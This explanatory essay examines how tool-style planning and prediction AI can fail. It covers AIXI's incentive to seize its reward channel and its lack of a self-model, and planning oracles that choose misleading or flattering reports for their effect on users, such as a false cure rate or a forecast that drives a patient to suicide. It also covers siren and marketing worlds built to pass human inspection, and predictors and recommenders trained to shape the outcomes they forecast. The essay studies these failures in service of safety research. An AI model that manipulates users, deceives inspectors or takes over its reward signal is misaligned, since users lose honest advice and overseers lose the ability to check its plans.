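# How planning and prediction systems built as tools can fail: reward channels, the boundary between agent and world, and self-modification

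## Planning tools and the ideal planner AIXI

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that produces information for a person to use and takes no actions itself. Holden Karnofsky proposed the idea in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. His model was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability or better across most intellectual work, could operate the same way and would be far safer than one that carries out its own plans. He criticized the institute for publishing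 almost nothing on the distinction between the two kinds of system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He called the design a planning oracle, meaning a tool AI that searches for a plan and reports it to a user instead of carrying it out. He wrote that such a design sounds safe in English, but that English hides where it goes wrong, so somebody has to read the mathematics. His example was AIXI, an idealised planner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. He claimed that a specialist can see from its equations that AIXI would try to gain control of its reward channel (the physical path by which reward reaches it), and that it assumes a boundary between itself and its world, so "it may drop an anvil on its own head". AIXI is an agent, unlike Google Maps, but a planning oracle also needs a model of the world and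 a search for the best plan. Yudkowsky expected AIXI and a planning oracle to be far more alike on the inside than on the outside.

### Actions, percepts and reward

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns how to act from rewards. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as a loop between an agent and an environment. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment sends back a percept. The percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

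The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a policy as a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. A policy specifies more than a list of moves because it can respond to percepts. Suppose an agent has two actions, the world has two possible percepts, and the loop runs for three cycles. There are eight possible lists of three moves. A policy must settle one choice in the first cycle, two in the second and four in the third, which makes seven two-way choices and 128 possible policies.

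The horizon is how far ahead rewards count. In Hutter's simplest version, the agent has a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles, and every reward up to cycle *m* counts in full. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), in its restatement of the ordinary agent, also multiplies later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten cycles away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that there is no uniquely correct way to trade near rewards against distant ones in tasks without a fixed end, so the designer has to pick one.

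In the interaction loop, the environment is everything outside the agent. Its rules can change over time, most of its state can be hidden, and it can contain people. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines its battery level, the condition of its body and whatever a teacher decides to give it. Everything that produces this reward, including the teacher, is part of the environment.

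### The universal prior

AIXI starts with no knowledge of which environment it faces, so it counts every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. This weighting is called the universal prior, and Ray Solomonoff devised it in the 1960s. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so a program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. Hutter traces the idea to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the facts, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

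Some writers use the term more loosely. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that implements relatives of AIXI in a web browser, applies it to any prior that gives every hypothesis a weight above zero, because a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. AIXI's length-weighted prior also meets this requirement. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states the condition formally as a positive weight for every environment in the class, with the weights summing to at most 1.

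AIXI then needs no separate mechanism for learning. As the history grows, it discards programs that produced the wrong percepts, and the rest keep their relative weights. It can also handle random environments, because a noisy world is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

A program's length depends on the programming language, so the same environment may take 40 bits in one language and 90 in another. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through an interpreter of fixed size. If the interpreter takes *c* bits, changing machines shrinks a program's weight by at most a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>, which enough data will eventually outweigh. But for a 100-bit interpreter the factor is about 10<sup>30</sup>, and an agent with a short life may never collect enough data. A bad prior can also keep an agent that acts from ever getting the data that would correct it. *Embedded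 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an example that Leike and Hutter published in 2015, the "dogmatic prior", which puts heavy weight on the hypothesis that the environment will give zero reward forever if the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent therefore never departs from that policy and never finds out that the hypothesis is false.

### AIXI's rule for choosing an action

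Hutter writes the whole agent in one line. With each observation and its reward folded into a single symbol for the percept, the action in cycle *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a* and *e* stand for action and percept, and *r* is the reward inside the percept. Subscripts give the cycle, where *k* is the current cycle, *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life, and 1:*m* means every cycle from the first to the last. The program *q* is one candidate for how the world works, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum limits it to programs that, given actions 1 to *m*, output exactly these percepts. Σ means "add up over all possibilities", max means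 "take the largest value", and arg max means "take the action that gives the largest value".

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one complete history, with every action and percept from cycle 1 to cycle *m*, and adds the weights of all the programs that would produce it. The early part of the history has already happened, so programs that get it wrong add nothing. The square bracket contains the total reward over the cycles still to come, and the formula multiplies that reward by the summed weight.

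The rest of the line works backwards from the end of the agent's life to the present. The sum over the final percept averages over what the world might send back, and the maximum over the final action picks the best last action for each situation the agent could be in by then. The same two steps repeat for each earlier cycle, back to *k*. Maxima and sums have to alternate because each action may depend on the percepts that arrive before it. A chess program searches in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, while AIXI averages over the possible replies.

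The weights of the surviving programs usually add up to less than 1. Dividing each weight by the total turns them into ordinary probabilities. This multiplies every action's score by the same factor, so the same action still scores highest.

### One choice worked by hand

In a simplified example, an agent in its last cycle can choose between two actions, L and R, and only two programs still fit the history. In reality, infinitely many programs always fit.

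| Environment program | Weight | After normalising | Reward for L | Reward for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The weights total 5/32, of which the shorter program has 4/32, so the normalized weights are 0.8 for the shorter program and 0.2 for the longer one. Action L scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. Action R scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.52, so AIXI picks R.

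The agent therefore picks R, even though R is probably the worse action. L yields 0.1 more reward under the program with four-fifths of the weight, but R yields 0.5 more under the other program, which is enough to give R the higher expected reward. The margin is thin. If the longer program needed 6 bits instead of 5, its share of the weight would fall from 1/5 to 1/9, R would score about 0.47, and the agent would pick L.

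Suppose the 6-bit version of the agent has one more cycle, with the same rewards on offer again. If it plays R first, the reward reveals which program is true, and it can pick the better action the second time. Its total reward is then 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 under the short program and 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 under the long one, for an average of about 1.02. If it plays L first, it learns nothing, because the reward is 0.5 under both programs, and the best it can expect over two cycles is 1.00. The agent therefore now chooses R, even without an added bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores exactly when it expects the information to bring more later reward than it gives up by exploring, and stops once it is sure enough.

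### Why people study an agent that nobody can run

No computer can evaluate this rule, because the last sum runs over infinitely many programs and no general method can determine whether a program that has so far printed nothing will ever print anything. Hutter describes AIXI as "only limit-computable", meaning that a computer can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value but cannot determine when it has settled. He regards AIXI as more a definition than an algorithm. Researchers have built scaled-down approximations, and one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error without being given the rules, but these are all small environments.

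Hutter's main reason for studying AIXI is that its definition is complete. Choosing the machine *U* and the lifetime *m* determines every action, so questions about how a pure reward maximiser would behave have mathematical answers. Those answers can still be hard to find. Hutter's 2012 list of questions includes whether an AIXI robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, which he leaves unanswered. Yudkowsky values the precision because it lets a critic show where a design fails without the designer replying that he meant something else. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter came to accept, after discussions with the institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button.

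AIXI also serves as an upper limit on performance. No other agent achieves a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior's weights. But another agent can beat AIXI in any particular world, and the average is only as sensible as the weights. The dogmatic prior is an example of badly chosen weights. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not explore enough to be sure of approaching the best possible behaviour in the long run, which Aslanides lists as a further defect.

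The theory remains in use. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though Hutter, who proposed AIXI, is one of them, so the assessment is not independent. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine, and they grant that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI. A theorem about AIXI shows what follows from maximising expected reward with unlimited computation. Applying it to a real system requires a further argument that the system shares whichever feature the proof relied on.

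### What the rule counts and what it leaves out

The square bracket contains a sum of rewards, and each reward is just a number that arrives in the percept alongside the camera image. No symbol stands for the chess game, or for whatever else the designer hoped the number would track. A future in which +1 arrives because the agent won therefore gets the same score as an equally weighted future in which +1 arrives because someone leaned on a button. Yudkowsky's remark about the reward channel builds on this point.

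His anvil problem arises because none of AIXI's hypotheses includes the computation that works out the arg max. Each hypothesis *q* is a program that takes actions as input and outputs percepts. It can describe a world containing the metal box of circuits that houses the agent, but nothing in the formula connects the fate of the box to the agent's ability to choose. If the box is crushed in cycle 10, the formula still takes maxima over the actions in cycles 11, 12 and so on, as if the agent could still act. Genewein and colleagues give a second reason for the gap, which is that all the hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain an exact copy of AIXI. A computable approximation would avoid this second difficulty, but it would keep the first unless its designers also changed the form of the hypotheses.

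### Predictors, planning oracles and acting agents

How much of this applies to a tool depends on the tool's design. In a conversation and emails a year before the public exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky described two programs to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. The first has two lines, which compute a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action and print it. The second, the Google Maps design, builds a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest utility. Both are tool AI, but only the second uses a utility function to select its output.

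| System | What it outputs | What selects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | A forecast | The data and the weighted hypotheses; nothing ranks forecasts by their consequences |
| Planning oracle | A description of a plan | A search for the plan with the highest predicted score |
| Acting agent | An action that takes effect directly | The same kind of search |

AIXI's equation contains a predictor. Without the maxima and the rewards, the weighted programs that remain forecast the next percept. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as the extension of ideal passive prediction to agents that act. The planning oracle adds the search over actions back to the predictor, but the mathematics of an arg max does not determine whether its result is sent to a motor or a printer.

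Karnofsky's 2012 case for tool AI rested on a distinction between tools and agents. A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter and summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. In most software, a programmer can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, and so can choose whether the program summarises the result or acts on it. Karnofsky disliked calling such a tool an "oracle" because, in the discussions he had seen, the word meant an AI with goals of its own that people keep locked in a box. His tool would have no goals, and he thought it a category error to describe it as "wanting" anything.

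Tallinn had already objected that the swap works in both directions. Anyone who connects a trivial "master" program to a good predictor has built an agent. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the bare predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was worried about a person using it to gain power. That is a fair reply on the question of motives, but in making it he concedes that the tool's safety depends partly on factors outside the tool.

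Karnofsky looked back on the episode in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, likely including the tool-agent distinction, but he no longer believed that any field had examined the question closely enough to supply such reasons. His change of mind about the experts leaves open whether the distinction itself holds up. For a planning oracle, much depends on the last step, the report. In Karnofsky's sketch, the report is a fixed display of whatever the search found. If designers instead have the system choose its explanation by the predicted effect on the reader, the explanation becomes another action selected by the arg max.

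## How a recommended plan acts on the world through its user

In May 2011 Karnofsky wrote out the Google Maps design as a few lines of pseudocode, in one of the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn later made public. In mathematical notation the program comes to

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; U\big(P(a, D)\big), \qquad \text{then } \mathrm{report}(a^{*})$$

The first line of the program builds the utility function *U*. Karnofsky required only that this step interpret a request about as well as a person would. For each action *a* on a list *A*, the prediction function *P* uses the action and the data *D* to predict an outcome, which *U* scores. The last line passes the highest-scoring action, *a*\*, to a display that breaks the plan into parts and shows what to expect at different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky fixed both *D* and *A* in advance, so the program never has to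 gather anything. If more data would help, he wrote in the 2012 essay, the tool can print a suggestion about what to collect and why.

Karnofsky thought that only *P* had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn also named *P*. He argued that the system was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or a full oracle that looked safe because everyone pictured it working on a narrow problem. Karnofsky did not fully accept this, because people are much smarter than insects and still cannot predict exactly what a given insect will do. He thought a system might similarly be able to cure diseases and design weapons without being able to predict individual humans very precisely.

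### Four parts that nobody had specified

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky called four components of this program "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they work. They are the parts that understand what the user wants, model the world, search for a plan and explain the result.

The pseudocode tries every possible action, which no real planner can do. Google Maps, for example, does not check every route. Yudkowsky would have started with A*, a standard algorithm that extends the most promising partial route first. If that ran too slowly, he would have moved to a weighted version, which guarantees only that the route is within a known factor of the best. Harder problems have no such guarantee. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but by his account it took researchers some thirty years to establish that every position can be solved in twenty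 moves or fewer and that some need all twenty. A planner's answer therefore depends on both its utility function and which plans its search finds easily. Yudkowsky also concluded that an oracle meant to outdo people on such problems must be capable of original computer science, because people got to twenty moves by inventing new algorithms and running them.

AIXI illustrates the trouble with the world model. In a comment under the reply, Karnofsky sketched a tool version of it. A program computes the best policy from Hutter's equation, prints it in readable form by a fixed procedure, and answers questions about its effects by another fixed procedure. People read the output, adjust the utility function until the policy looks safe, and then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI contains nothing readable to print. We know only which percepts its hypotheses output. One might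 simulate atoms and another something no physicist would recognise, and the resulting policy is a set of bare motor commands. The user's choice of goals would also be limited, because any goal put into Hutter's formula would have to be a quantity computed from percepts.

Karnofsky replied that he was not recommending AIXI, and that ordinary software copes with the same difficulty. No driver could make sense of Google Maps' raw calculations, but the route display shows him what he needs. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to explain any of its recommendations. Karnofsky guessed that its engineers had good interfaces for explaining them, but neither man offered evidence.

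The remaining two components, understanding the user and explaining the plan, are hard to separate. Yudkowsky asked what a display should list as an "effect". Suppose a plan frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A display with no information about the value of music may omit this. Listing every changed file would include it, but every plan changes far too many things for the user to read the whole list. Choosing which effects to list requires much of the same knowledge of human preferences that the utility function needs. The display is therefore a weak check on the utility function if both rely on the same faulty model. If that model gives music no value, the planner overwrites the music and the display omits the loss.

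### Three objectives for the report

To get better explanations than Karnofsky's fixed display can give, a designer may have the system generate many candidate reports, predict how the user would react to each, and print the best one. The designer then has to define "best". Yudkowsky considered three definitions.

One is that the user's beliefs should become accurate. Yudkowsky borrowed his example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The oracle prints that there is none, that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The oracle has predicted that the patient will respond by killing himself, and he does. The forecast was correct, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

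The example needs a score that rewards both truth and low cost, since truth alone gives no reason to prefer this answer to any other true one. But a sensible designer might specify "the cheapest of the correct answers". The answer counts as correct because printing it brings about what it predicts, a problem that also affects systems that only predict.

A second definition is that the outcome should be good according to the system's utility function. Accuracy then matters only where it improves the outcome. Suppose a treatment cures 70% of the patients who accept it. If the system reports that figure, half of patients accept, and the treatment cures 35% of all patients. If it reports 95%, nine in ten accept, and the treatment cures 63%. A system searching for the best outcome would report the false figure. The patients gain here, and some doctors might be tempted to do the same. But if the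 utility function is wrong, a false report also persuades the user to accept a plan they could otherwise have recognized as a mistake.

The third definition is that the report should please the user. Yudkowsky's example was a report that persuades the user to take drugs. A less extreme example is a report that approves of whatever the user already wanted to do, since this will usually please them more than a report that finds a fault in the plan.

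Whether a search can exploit the reader in these ways depends on what *P* assumes when it evaluates an action, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a page that reposted this part of the 2012 essay, raised this question. *P* could assume that people carry the action out, or only that the program outputs it. In the treatment example, if *P* assumes that the patient takes the treatment, both reports score 70% and the lie gains nothing. If *P* assumes only that the report appears on the screen, the honest report scores 35% and the lie scores 63%.

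Assuming that people comply seems safer, but it can lead to worse recommendations. Another commenter thought Karnofsky had this assumption in mind. On that reading, an oracle asked to make its user happy would openly print an instruction to take drugs, which the user could refuse. But suppose a milder treatment cures 50% of those who accept it, and 90% of patients accept it when the report describes it honestly. It would cure 45% of all patients, against 35% for the stronger treatment. A planner that assumes compliance would still recommend the stronger one, and fewer people would get well. A designer therefore has a good reason to let the planner take account of what users will really do, but that change also rewards manipulation.

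### Plans that a person cannot check

The user's freedom to reject a plan protects him only if he can tell a bad plan from a good one. Yudkowsky's first example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If it recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a position that a formula has rated. His second was an oracle that prints a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will even fold into the right shape.

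Those limits apply to checking by argument, but people can also check by trial, by playing the pawn move or making the protein and testing it. Some answers are also hard to find but easy to check. Factoring 391 takes some work, but one multiplication confirms that it equals 17 × 23. Trials help least with plans for a whole economy or government, because nobody can run such plans twice and their worst effects may not appear for years.

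Designers could try to fix this by requiring that the plan be understandable. Yudkowsky imagined them adding this requirement to the utility function after taking the first dozen answers on faith. But a program cannot score understanding directly, so it has to score something it can measure or predict, such as whether the user reports that he understands or answers questions about the plan correctly. The search then favours plans and reports that produce those signs, and an explanation that skips the one awkward step may produce them more reliably than one that includes it. A strict limit on the length or complexity of plans resists this better, because it gives the search no score to raise. However, it also rules out many of the plans that people could not have found for themselves, which were the reason for building the oracle.

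In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. He credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing that a summary may omit a plan's downside or present it as attractively as possible.

### How a wide search selects overrated plans

A planner with a fixed display and no model of its reader still tends to recommend plans it has overrated, because it estimates the value of many plans and takes the arg max, the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose every plan is worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. A single estimate is right on average, but the highest of ten independent estimates is 6, which is 1 too high, except in the one case out of 1,024 where all ten are too low.

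The overrating is harmless there because the plans are all equally good, but it does great harm if a few plans have serious flaws that the score doesn't reflect. Suppose that the values of ordinary plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that the planner scores these plans correctly. One plan in 10,000 scores 11 but is really worth −100 because of a hidden flaw.

| Plans examined | Chance that a flawed plan is among them | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
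|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.1 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10.6 | −59.5 |

Searching 30 plans instead of 10 improves the result. Beyond 30, the score keeps rising slowly while the true value falls sharply, and a user who saw only the score would think the wider search was working. These invented numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the flawed plans score higher than the best sound ones. If the flawed plans scored 8 instead of 11, a wide search would almost never choose one.

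Armstrong gave a reason to expect the worst plans to rank near the top. He imagined a superintelligent AI with evil aims that can choose only which future worlds to show human inspectors, each with a way to bring it about, and is otherwise honest. The inspectors' tests are far simpler than a whole world, so the AI can design a world that passes them all but contains horrors they don't detect. Armstrong called this a siren world. He pointed out that such a world is possible even without the AI, so a search through all possible worlds for whatever the inspectors like best may find it even if nobody planned a deception.

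He granted that truly good worlds might outnumber siren worlds, since concealment takes extra machinery. But he described another kind, "marketing worlds", which are designed only to impress the inspectors. Some of a good world's resources must go into making it good, so it will usually look less impressive than a marketing world. Extra rounds of inspection do not solve this. If the inspectors read an automatic summary, then run a more thorough automatic check, and then look for themselves, the search favours worlds that pass all three.

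His remedy was to search less hard. The inspectors could choose at random among all the worlds they find acceptable, or limit the number of candidates. A thousand random worlds would probably contain neither a trap nor anything good. Armstrong preferred to start from about 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already believe are important. These give 2<sup>25</sup> possible futures, or about 33.5 million, which he thought few enough to make a marketing world unlikely. The proposal fails if one of the options is to switch on an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval.

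One reader pointed out that accepting a lower score does not improve a world in ways the score ignores. That seems right, because a weaker search stops selecting against those qualities without selecting for them. Armstrong's thought experiment also cannot establish the most important quantity, which is how common highly rated bad plans are compared with good ones. How wide a search can safely be depends on that ratio.

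### Where these arguments do not reach

Most tools in 2012 had no model of the user and did not search widely enough for this problem to arise. A route finder has data on roads and traffic but not on the driver's fears or habits, so it cannot choose a route for its effect on his state of mind. Several commenters made this objection to Yudkowsky. One complained that he had attacked a small subset of the vast range of possible tools, and that his point about the Rubik's Cube plainly did not apply to Google Maps, which exists and does no original research. Another noted that many AI systems store their knowledge in a form people can read, so an operator could follow the reasoning behind a plan.

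This is a fair defence of tools in general, but a weaker defence of Karnofsky's proposal, which was to build a general intelligence as a tool. An AI that can plan across most areas of human life will need to predict people, so it loses the protection that a route finder gets from not modelling them. His other safeguard, a display that no utility function drives, still works for a general intelligence. It keeps the system from choosing a report's wording to steer the reader, provided that *P* does not depend on the reader's reaction. Yudkowsky conceded that such a display was "not unthinkable" for a superhuman planner, but he expected it to be hard to build, because he seems to choose his own words by their consequences when he writes. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

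A tool can also do damage through its users without modelling them. In Gwern's example, countless drivers follow the routes that Google Maps and Waze display, and their combined response changes the traffic. A route that is best for each driver separately can slow all of them down. In the extreme case, Braess's paradox, opening another road makes everyone's journey longer. People have often accused navigation apps of worsening traffic in this way, especially in Los Angeles. This can happen without deception or a hidden flaw in any single route, because the program scores each route as if only one car would take it.

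### Whether people will keep using tools as tools

Gwern's main argument is that even if somebody builds a safe planning oracle, people will replace it with an agent. His economic reason starts from Amdahl's law, according to which the steps that nobody speeds up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If a person's approval takes half the time of a trading decision, a better algorithm can at most double the speed of the process. The person's share of the time also grows as the machine improves. If the machine takes nine minutes and the person takes one, making the machine ten times faster cuts the total to 1.9 minutes, and the person accounts for more than half of that.

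Gwern sees the same progression in advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, he says, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, and since then people have contributed mainly by preparing openings. He adds that customers never wanted advice, since someone who asks for a route wants to be at the destination. Yudkowsky had argued that programs that make suggestions look typical only because people notice them, whereas much ordinary software acts without asking, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix.

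Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to spend on a problem and when to look something up. He offers a short proof that agents need never do worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, and then it performs as well as the tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting does not help. It also covers only performance, so it does not show that an agent would limit itself to answering when that was safer.

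Karnofsky had already heard a version of the competitive argument in 2012. He replied that a programmer who launched an agent to get ahead would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe agents. He concluded that the right precaution was security against reckless launches. His reply is a reasonable answer to the institute, which wanted support for such a theory, but in it he does not dispute the prediction that people will prefer agents.

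For some years the prediction looked doubtful. In a 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant judged both camps "fairly wrong" because single systems had become far more general than supporters of tool AI had expected but were "extremely non-agentic". The second observation is now out of date, since by October 2026 companies were selling language models as agents that write and run code, operate other software and work for long stretches on one instruction. Gwern's economic argument has held up well. His argument about intelligence is harder to judge, because these models acquired much of their breadth from learning to predict text, before developers trained them heavily to act. Gwern himself notes how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, imitated agents after learning only to predict.

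Developers commonly build such an agent by putting a model in a loop that runs the model's output on a computer, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. This loop is close to the trivial "master" program that Tallinn warned about. The same model can also answer questions in a chat window, where a person reads the answer and decides what to do. Many coding agents fall between these two cases, because they require approval before running a command but let the user turn that requirement off. Karnofsky was right that designers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, but in these products the user often decides what that step is.

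## Failures of systems that only predict

A system that only predicts avoids some of the problems of planning oracles because it does not search for a plan. But people use forecasts to decide what to do, so the forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens next. The planning oracle that predicted a patient's death exploited this effect, which can also occur with a system trained only for accuracy.

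A predictor can also fail before anyone reads its output. Some of the programs in the universal prior simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, and some researchers argue that those inhabitants could influence its predictions.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. A high figure frightens readers into withdrawing, and a low one reassures them. The example comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. With a slightly different formula from theirs, let a published forecast *p* make the true chance of a run

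$$f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9\,p^2(3 - 2p)$$

The most reassuring forecast still leaves a 5% chance of a run, and the most alarming one raises it to 95%. A printed forecast *p* is accurate when *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point. This formula has three fixed points, at about 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941. The newspaper would be accurate whether it printed 5.9% or 94.1%, but the bank would probably survive the first forecast and fail after the second.

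To choose between them, the forecaster needs a score. A common one is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and confident mistakes score far below that. The rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the event gets the highest expected score by reporting the true chance. When the forecast does affect the event, the scores look like this:

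| Published forecast | True chance of a run after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 5.3% | −0.212 |
| 5.9% | 5.9% | −0.224 |
| 20% | 14.4% | −0.422 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.693 |
| 94.1% | 94.1% | −0.224 |
| 96.6% | 94.7% | −0.212 |

The forecasts of 5.9% and 94.1% get exactly the same score because a ruined bank is as predictable as a sound one, so the score gives no reason to favour the forecast that leaves the bank solvent. A forecast of 50% scores worse because the bank is then equally likely to survive or fail. In general, the score rewards forecasts that make the world more predictable.

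The highest scores go to forecasts of 3.4% and 96.6%, and neither matches the true chance of a run. Suppose the system starts from the accurate forecast of 5.9% and lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point. The direct penalty is tiny, because for small errors it grows with the square of the error. But the lower figure also calms readers and reduces the true chance of a run by about 0.03 percentage points, and a rarer run is easier to predict. Lowering the forecast keeps raising the score until the forecast reaches about 3.4%, when the true chance is 5.3%.

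For any scoring rule that normally makes the truth the only best report, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case with a single fixed point where some other report scores higher. They also prove that if readers' reactions vary smoothly and somewhat randomly from case to case, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random reaction rules, the average gap between the best report and the truth was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Those reaction rules were arbitrary, so the figure doesn't show how large the error would be in a real market.

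Changing the scoring rule helps only in a narrow case. If an event has two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule whose best reports are as close to the truth as they like. But the closer the reports get, the more unevenly the rule penalises errors, and an error near two-thirds may be penalised enormously more than the same error near one-half. The rule also favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can get arbitrarily close. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation in his two-outcome model, though he assumed particular forms for the forecast's influence.

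For most of the history of scoring rules, researchers assumed that forecasters could not influence the events they predicted. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy states this as a condition.

### When training for accuracy rewards influence

A real system will publish 3.4% only if something compares forecasts by the scores they earn after readers have reacted. Fitting a model to last year's banking records does not do this, because those outcomes are already settled and no forecast can improve its score by changing them. The fitted model might print 20% and be wrong, but that error would not have been selected for improving the score.

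If the newspaper retrains the model after each publication on the results of the last forecast, each new forecast is *f* of the old one. A first forecast of 40% leads to 37%, then 32%, then 27%, and eventually settles at 5.9%. A first forecast of 60% climbs to 94.1%. Oesterheld and colleagues regard procedures of this kind as safer than maximising the score, because they end in true forecasts and nothing selects the fixed point for a purpose. That is an advantage if the worry is a system with hidden aims, but the depositors' savings still depend on the first forecast.

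A developer might select versions of the model by running many of them in different cities and keeping the ones with the best live scores. Some versions will happen to push their local depositors towards a predictable outcome. They score better, so the developer copies them. None of these versions has to contain a plan, or even any representation of its own influence.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a deliberately simple task. In each round, a learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A bad guess in one round can therefore improve the score in the next. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses to reduce the current round's error,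 did not learn to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of high scorers. With this addition, learners could fail the test badly, making bad guesses that made later rounds easier, although the measure of error was the same.

They call such an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and "revealed" when a change in the training method makes the learner respond to it. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change interests, so the result is evidence about the training methods, not about how easily real readers' interests change.

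The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner that gave up reward to make one copy easier would move to another before it could benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. Setting a learner to ignore all future reward did not reliably fix the problem either. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed a second test even with that setting.

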